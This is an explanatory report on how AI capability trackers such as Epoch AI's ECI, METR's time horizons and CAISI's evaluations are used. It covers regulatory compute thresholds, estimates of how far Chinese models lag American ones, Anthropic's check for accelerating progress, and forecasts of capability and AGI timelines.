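Epoch AI lists three models at 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, slightly above the European threshold: Mistral Large, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Aramco's Metabrain. How much an estimate like this reveals depends on its margin of error. The following table assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction and treats Epoch AI's margins as 90% intervals:

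| Margin | Range around 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Chance that the true value is above 10<sup>25</sup> | Estimate needed to be 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 56% | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Factor of 10 | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 53% | 10<sup>26</sup> |

With a tenfold margin, the estimate is barely better than chance at showing whether the model exceeds the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. The developer's own figure could also leave some doubt, since 30% either side of 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> is 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a range that includes the threshold. But under the guidelines, the duty to notify depends on the developer's estimate, so a developer that calculates 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> must notify the Commission even though the true total may turn out to be lower.

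Hardware data rarely settles the question either. At the speed assumed earlier for Grok 4, about 2,900 H100s could do 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days using only around 4 megawatts, far less than the data centres Epoch AI tracks by satellite. Chip counts can show that a very small company couldn't have crossed the threshold, but for most serious developers they show only that it was possible.

The Commission can request a developer's technical documentation, which must cover the computing resources used, so it doesn't need an outside estimate as proof. Outside estimates are more useful for deciding which developers to ask. If a developer had sent no notification, an estimate of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for its model would be a good reason to request the documents. An estimate of 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> would be a weaker reason, but making the request takes little effort.

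Companies that modify someone else's model may also need an estimate of its training compute. According to the European Commission, they generally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, that limit is about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A tenfold error in the estimate would change the limit tenfold.

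### The case for and against

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can be applied before training starts, because developers reserve chips months in advance and so know roughly how much compute they will use. Benchmarks can be run only once there is a model to test, and the scores depend on prompts, harnesses and effort settings. A company can also tune a model to raise its scores or, if low scores meant fewer duties, to lower them. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the most suitable one at present, partly because developers can calculate it fairly easily.

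The European threshold is also only a starting point. A developer whose model is above the threshold can use benchmark results to argue that it falls well short of the most advanced models, but the developer has to make that case itself. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

These corrections are necessary because models with similar abilities can need very different amounts of compute. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, which is above the European threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, released two months later, took 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below it, yet Epoch AI gives both models an ECI of 129. GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the ECI, but its final training run probably used less compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5's run used 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>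 FLOP, so GPT-5 was probably below the threshold in California's law.

The rule on parent models creates another gap. A developer could train a large model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, keep it private, and use its answers to train a smaller model with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Generating the answers would count towards the smaller model's total, but training the large model would not. The smaller model could have much of the large one's ability and stay below the threshold. The Commission could still designate it, but only after learning how capable it was.

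A fixed threshold also covers more models as training runs grow. France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their companies, and experts including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold without amending the Act. The Commission's 2026 priorities include a review, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but in April it still had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

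Trackers have had some part in this debate. The Commission's research service published *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study of the question by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025). One of its four contributors, Jaime Sevilla, co-founded Epoch AI.

Raising the threshold would spare developers whose models are no longer near the frontier, but it would also miss more of the efficient models that are near it. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require new legislation. The law also calls for a state department to advise on updating the law's scope. Regulators can reasonably use compute thresholds to decide which models to examine first, but they need capability tests to decide which ones are dangerous.

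### CAISI's index of Chinese and American models

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has used capability scores to estimate how many months Chinese models are behind American ones. Its earlier reports compared models test by test, which gave no single measure of the gap. In CAISI (2025), Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% to GPT-5's 92% on one mathematics competition, but 40% to GPT-5's 74% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

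For its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, CAISI (2026) combined the results using a simpler form of item response theory than the ECI's:

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. Each task has its own difficulty, while the ECI gives one difficulty to a whole benchmark. The formula also has no slope, so a given lead in capability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every task. On the ECI, that amount depends on the benchmark's slope.

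CAISI scores models' capabilities in points. A 200-point lead means roughly three times the odds of solving a task, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each with a 95% margin of error of just under 30 points. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

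CAISI's fit gives equal weight to each of the five subject areas, and to each benchmark within an area. Adding another mathematics test therefore doesn't increase the weight of mathematics, whereas it could in the ECI. But ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning benchmark among the nine that CAISI ran on V4 Pro, so it counted as much as three mathematics competitions together.

### Was DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind?

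CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months, because by CAISI's reading they put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Most of the disagreement comes from three tests that DeepSeek's report did not include, shown in the first three rows:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
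|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (visual puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

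PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are not public, so DeepSeek would have struggled to tune its model for them. Tuning for public tests could explain why V4 Pro was only 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but 16 points behind on PortBench. However, the private tests are also harder. The mathematics tests are nearly saturated, so they would hide a real difference between the models even if nobody had tuned for them.

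CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked the tests on which V4 Pro did worst. The evaluation is still open to criticism. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench for mistakes. CAISI tested V4 Pro on only part of the hacking benchmark and estimated the rest of the score. It also limited the number of tokens models could use on agent tasks, which could lower the score of a cheap model that needs more tokens to reach the same result. And as a US government body, CAISI may face pressure to show that American models are ahead.

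The ECI is a useful check because it comes from a nonprofit and uses a different but overlapping set of benchmarks. In Epoch AI's September table, V4 Pro scores 149.2, with a 90% interval of 147.5 to 151.2, and GPT-5 is fixed at 150. Opus 4.6 scores 155.0 and GPT-5.4 scores 156.5, and both intervals lie entirely above V4 Pro's. The ECI therefore supports CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 and counts against the two-month figure.

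It gives less support to the precise number of months. Measuring the lag from when a record-setting American model first reached the Chinese model's score gives 8.6 months for V4 Pro. The lag would be 10.5 months if V4 Pro's true score were at the bottom of its interval, and 5.2 months if it were at the top. Another way is to divide the gap in scores by the usual pace of progress, which is 14 points per year. V4 Pro was 12.5 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out the day before, so this method gives a lag of nearly 11 months.

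### Later reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it roughly level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in its announcement, which focused on coding. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower.

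The six-month and earlier eight-month figures are not quite comparable because the report on GLM-5.2 covers four subject areas instead of five. It leaves out abstract reasoning, on which V4 Pro had done badly. In cybersecurity alone, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

A customer might see an even smaller difference in cybersecurity. CAISI tested the American models with their outer safety filters off to measure what they could do, but the public versions have those filters on. GLM-5.2 refused none of the 10 exploit-development tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards, so it may be more useful than the American models for some hacking work, even though it is less capable.

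CAISI and its British counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, but only on cybersecurity, so they did not estimate its overall lag. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3's combined cybersecurity score has a wide uncertainty interval because it comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of those tasks, whereas the leading models did in about half.

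Applying the same method to the ECI scores of all three models gives the following lags. The ranges reflect the uncertainty in the Chinese models' scores but not in the American ones:

| Model | CAISI's estimate of its lag | Lag on the ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | about 8 months | 8.6 months | 5.2–10.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | about 6 months | 7.0 months | 6.2–8.3 |
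| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | none given | 4.4 months | 2.8–7.2 |

The gap may have narrowed over these three months, but the ranges overlap and the models come from different companies. K3's weak hacking results don't contradict its high ECI score, since the ECI barely covers cybersecurity. Each lag applies to the day the model came out, and the gap then grows with every advance in the United States until a better Chinese model appears.

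CAISI was reportedly ordered in June to stop publishing evaluations, but the order evidently allowed some reports on Chinese models, since these two came out in July. If CAISI publishes less about American models, outsiders will find it harder to check the American side of the comparison.

### Anthropic's private version of the ECI

Anthropic has adapted the ECI for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. One risk is that AI speeds up AI research, which then produces better AI. The company looks for signs of this feedback loop by checking whether its models' scores have started to rise faster.

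The web summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Anthropic used the method for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The company combined Epoch AI's public data with results from its own tests, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. It then fitted two straight lines to its models' scores over time, one before a chosen model and one after it, and divided the second slope by the first. A ratio of 1 means the pace of progress stayed the same, and 2 means it doubled.

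| Model where the line may bend | ECI points per year before | ECI points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

All three ratios show faster progress, but the highest is the least reliable. Only about two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so a 3-point error in Mythos Preview's score could change the last slope by around 18 points per year. An error that large is plausible because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. The choice of benchmarks could also raise or lower its score.

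Anthropic concluded that the acceleration was real but attributed it to advances by human researchers, not to AI. The scores can't confirm that explanation, because they would rise the same way whatever the cause. Testing it would require records of who or what made each advance and how long the work would have taken without AI. Outsiders also can't repeat the calculation, because most of the benchmarks are private and the scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI.

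Epoch AI's public index allows a rough check. Claude Opus 4 scored 143.0 in May 2025, Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 that November and Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. Anthropic's pace therefore rose from about 14 points per year to about 23, a ratio of 1.7. Given the uncertainty in Fable 5's score alone, the second figure could be anywhere from 17 to 29.

Progress across the industry was much steadier. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Fable 5, the highest score rose by about 15 points per year, close to the long-term rate of 14. Opus 4 was 4 points behind OpenAI's o3 in May 2025, while Fable 5 set a record. Catching up with OpenAI can therefore explain at least part of Anthropic's acceleration. A feedback loop at Anthropic could look the same at first, so the company would have to watch whether it kept gaining on other developers.

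The method also detects a feedback loop only after a delay. Mythos Preview's score reflects the people and tools that built it. If Mythos Preview speeds up research, the effect will appear in the scores of later models.

### Official reports

Many policymakers see tracker data only in official reports. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, used Epoch AI's data to show that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold per year. Stanford's 2025 *AI Index* repeated Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. This made the 900-fold figure better known, though it rests on only four models.

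## How forecasters use the data

The simplest way to forecast AI capability is to draw a line through past record scores and extend it:

predicted score = latest record score + points per year × years ahead

The ECI suits this method because its record scores have risen in nearly straight lines for long periods, even though Epoch AI doesn't use release dates to calculate them. The forecast will be right only if the causes of past gains continue at the same strength. Ho and colleagues note that slower growth in computing power could flatten the line, and that AI systems that help with AI research could steepen it.

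Epoch AI must also keep finding benchmarks hard enough to distinguish between new models, and a ten-point gain on its scale must represent about as much progress from 170 as from 140.

### Two measurements of a faster pace

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, including 17 that set a record. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend, tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and found that 8 April 2024 fitted best. Record scores rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the two lines beat a single line 80% to 90% of the time, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity.

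In 2026, Epoch AI split the models by type instead of by date. Record scores rose 14 points per year among models that reason before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, and 6 points per year among models that don't.

| | Late-2025 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| How the data are split | By date | By type of model |
| Start of the data | December 2021 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
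| Can scores jump at the split? | No | Yes |
| Slower pace (points per year) | 8.3 | 6 |
| Faster pace (points per year) | 15.5 | 14 |

The two analyses may reflect the same event, even though the April 2024 bend in the earlier one came five months before the first reasoning models. The method can make a bend appear too early. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line in the 2026 analysis was already 4.7 points above the other line. Two lines that have to meet can't reproduce a jump like that, so the second one has to start climbing sooner. If the two 2026 lines are extended backwards, they cross in February 2024, well within the earlier analysis's 90% interval for the bend (March 2023 to August 2024).

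The result also depends on the start date. In the late-2025 data, the record rose from 109 for Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points per year, which is not much slower than the recent pace. It then rose by 1.5 points in the 13 months to April 2024. The "slow" period before the bend therefore began with fast growth, which an analysis starting with GPT-4 leaves out. The early scores are very uncertain (the 90% interval for GLaM is 89 to 116), and Epoch AI says that dropping the models from before 2023 didn't substantially change its conclusions.

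Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding in a way closer to real forecasting. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four series, checked how well each curve predicted the following months, then added the next data point and repeated the process. The series were the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML.

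On the first three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. The choice makes little difference to a forecast for next month but a large difference to one for 2030.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't concentrated on in training. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change might not show up. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

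METR's time horizons appear to support the ECI, since they also began to grow faster in 2024. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that both measures could be distorted in the same way, because people design benchmarks with current models in mind. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their tasks had nothing in common.

### Testing the line on later models

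Suppose a forecaster started from GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.1 and came out in December 2025, and added 15.5 points per year. The prediction for 9 June 2026 would be 162.7. Claude Fable 5 came out that day and scored 162.5.

This is less impressive than it looks, because Fable 5's 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8 is consistent with any pace from about 9 to 22 points per year since GPT-5.2 Pro. The timing also helped, because record scores rise in steps when new models come out, while the forecast line rises every day. By 31 August the same forecast had reached 166.2, but the record was still 162.5. Three days later, GPT-6 Astra came out with a score of 166, which brought the record back close to the forecast.

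A better test uses several starting points and several later models. These predictions all use 15.5 points per year and starting scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 table:

| Starting model | Starting score | Claude Fable 5, June (scored 162.5) | GPT-6 Astra, September (scored 166) | Claude Fable 5.2, November (scored 174) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | 164.8 | 168.4 | 171.4 |
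| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | 163.0 | 166.6 | 169.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 150.3 | 160.7 | 164.3 | 167.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 153.1 | 161.7 | 165.3 | 168.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 155.1 | 162.7 | 166.3 | 169.2 |

For the first two models, every prediction is within 2.5 points, a good result for such a simple method, though assuming a pace of 14 points per year would have worked about as well. For Claude Fable 5.2, every prediction is 3 to 7 points too low.

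Epoch AI's trend line gives a 90% interval for the score of the next record-setting model, based on refitting the line to 500 resamplings of the ECI data and allowing for the usual scatter around it. For 12 November, the line predicted 168.0, with an interval of 164.5 to 174.1. In the 11 November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. About one record in 20 should land above the interval by chance, so a score at its upper edge is only weak evidence of another acceleration. The score may also not be on quite the same scale as the line.

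### When the scale changes before the deadline

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the ECI's switch to Bayesian fitting to 4 November, one week before that report. Álvarez and Barry (2026) write in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the switch was meant to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. It also changed how the answers to ECI forecasts that were still open would be calculated.

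One such forecast is Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a market on a site where people bet play money. It copies a question from a forecasting survey for 2026 by the website AI Digest. In spring 2026, these were the odds:

| Highest score in 2026 | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Below 165 | 17% | 10% |
| 165–170 | 21% | 18% |
| 170–175 | 29% | 28% |
| 175–180 | 19% | 26% |
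| 180 or more | 14% | 19% |

If the odds are spread evenly within each range, the market's middle estimate was about 172 in March and 174 in April. Epoch AI's straight-line trend, fitted later with more data, reaches only 169.9 by 31 December. The traders expected faster progress than that, and so far they have been closer. Their success is modest, though, because they also gave substantial odds to a wide range of outcomes.

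Fable 5.2's score is just below the boundary at 175. A revision like the one that probably raised Claude Fable 5's score by about 1.5 points over the summer would move Fable 5.2 into the next range, even if the model itself didn't change. Under Manifold's rules, Epoch AI's latest official scores count even after a revision. If the meaning of the scores has changed, the person who resolves the market may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. Traders therefore have to forecast Epoch AI's methods and that person's judgement as well as AI progress.

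A single point on the ECI can decide a forecaster's bet, so small technical choices in calculating it can matter. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that Epoch AI enters a perfect benchmark score as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, that implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while entering it as 99% would imply 22 points. The effect on a published ECI score should be much smaller, because the index combines many benchmarks.

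Revisions to time horizons can also change how forecasting questions resolve. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. With a doubling time of 131 days, that increase equals nearly three months of progress, enough to resolve a question about when horizons would pass three hours.

Someone writing a forecasting question can avoid most of this by specifying which edition of Epoch AI's data and code will be used. They could save a copy on the day the question opens and score new models with it. This works well for a few months, but if the question lasts several years, the saved benchmarks would probably become saturated before the deadline.

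### The forecast for 2028 and the share due to better algorithms

The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues includes a longer forecast. Record scores on the paper's own scale were rising by 0.55 units per year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points. Extending this trend gives a score of 4.4 units in October 2028, or an ECI of roughly 192. The paper converts this score into a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks).

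Progress so far has been faster than this forecast. The line passes through about 164 in early September 2026 and 166 in mid-November, so GPT-6 Astra was 2 points above it and Claude Fable 5.2 nearly 8. The conversion between the two scales is approximate, but that probably can't explain all of an 8-point gap.

The paper also estimates how much progress comes from better algorithms rather than more computing power. It uses this formula:

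capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. When b rises, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. The compute required falls by a factor of e<sup>Δb/k</sup> each year, where Δb is the rise in b over that year.

Compute and algorithms have improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. They found that b had risen by 0.297 per year among record-setting models, excluding those trained on a larger model's answers. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year.

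Ten times as much training compute adds about 9 ECI points, and a year of better algorithms adds about 7 with no extra compute. By this estimate, algorithms account for slightly more than half of the 13-point yearly gain.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because small changes in k have a large effect:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Annual fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
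| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. All three families come from one developer, and none of their models reasons before answering. The formula also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which the researchers couldn't test with the available data. The estimate is good evidence that algorithms improve quickly, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a threefold annual saving from a tenfold one.

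### How soon would an acceleration show?

If AI began to speed up AI research, governments and developers would want to know quickly. Ho and colleagues used simulated benchmark scores to test how soon they could detect it. Simulated capability rose steadily, then suddenly began to rise two, four or eight times as fast. A program given only the scores fitted a line with one bend to the record-setting models and raised an alarm if the second slope was steep enough compared with the first.

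With a moderate amount of noise, the program detected a doubling within two to three months. The size of the acceleration made little difference, but increasing the noise eightfold made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did.

The program also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pace of progress doubles in a given period, and the program always detects it when it does. Out of 100 periods, it would raise 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so an alarm would be right less than a quarter of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

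On the real scores, the same program found that progress sped up in April 2024 to 1.95 times its earlier rate. This was below the threshold of 2, so the program did not raise an alarm. A lower threshold would have caught the change but produced even more false alarms.

More detailed evidence from inside a company could help confirm an alarm. METR published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, based partly on the company's private version of the ECI. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated that progress there had about doubled. METR's benchmark figure was higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models, which can reveal an acceleration earlier. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

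### From trend lines to AGI timelines

Many forecasts predict when AI will reach a milestone rather than what it will score. The milestone might be the ability to do most AI research, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly human-level ability at most intellectual work. Forecasters usually combine trackers' data with other inputs. For example, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), a podcast episode from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists the ECI, Epoch AI's report on acceleration and METR's time horizons among its sources, along with the AI Futures Model.

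That model comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. It extends METR's time horizons to estimate when AI could automate coding and how much that would speed up AI research. Forecasts that share this input are not independent, so an error in METR's trend could push several of them in the same direction.

The doubling time has a large effect on such forecasts, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the time horizon is now 16 hours, and the milestone requires a horizon of either a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours):

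| Doubling time | Wait for a working month | Wait for a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's original trend) | 24 months | 49 months |
| 131 days (*Time Horizon 1.1*, since 2023) | 15 months | 30 months |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 12 months | 25 months |

Using the newest doubling time instead of the oldest halves the forecast wait until models reach a milestone. Changing the milestone from year-long tasks to month-long tasks also halves the wait, and no measurement can show which milestone is right. METR's horizons cover mainly software tasks with clear instructions, so a forecaster also has to decide how much longer it will take models to handle messier work.

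Forecasters can also use the four-axis version of the ECI to estimate when models will pass people, because it places groups of people on the same scales as models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) extends the trend in fluid intelligence, the ability needed for unfamiliar puzzles, and finds that models would pass the most capable groups of people in 2027 and 2028. But four of its ten runs placed the groups of people differently, which moved the dates by a few months to years.

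### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasts based on past trends have tended to be too cautious. Ho and colleagues checked what a straight line would have predicted in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and describe its estimates for the next year as slightly too low. The error can look larger on the ECI, where adding 8.3 points per year (the pace before growth sped up in 2024) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 gives 139 for August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 that month. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose September 2024 as close to the worst possible starting date, so these errors show how badly a trend can fail when methods change, not how large the usual error is.

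METR's original trend was no more accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. If the record had doubled every seven months, it would have been about three hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out a year later. METR measured 12 hours, and the lower end of its wide interval was above five. METR had said at the outset that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, based on only six data points. A four-month doubling time would have given about seven hours, which is inside the interval.

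In early 2026, the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated from the revised data that horizons had been growing about tenfold per year since 2024. It suggested a median of three years until AGI, but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 because developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results, and couldn't keep doing so once it took up a large share of their computing budgets. METR's November figure of one doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth per year, so the slowdown has not yet appeared in its data.
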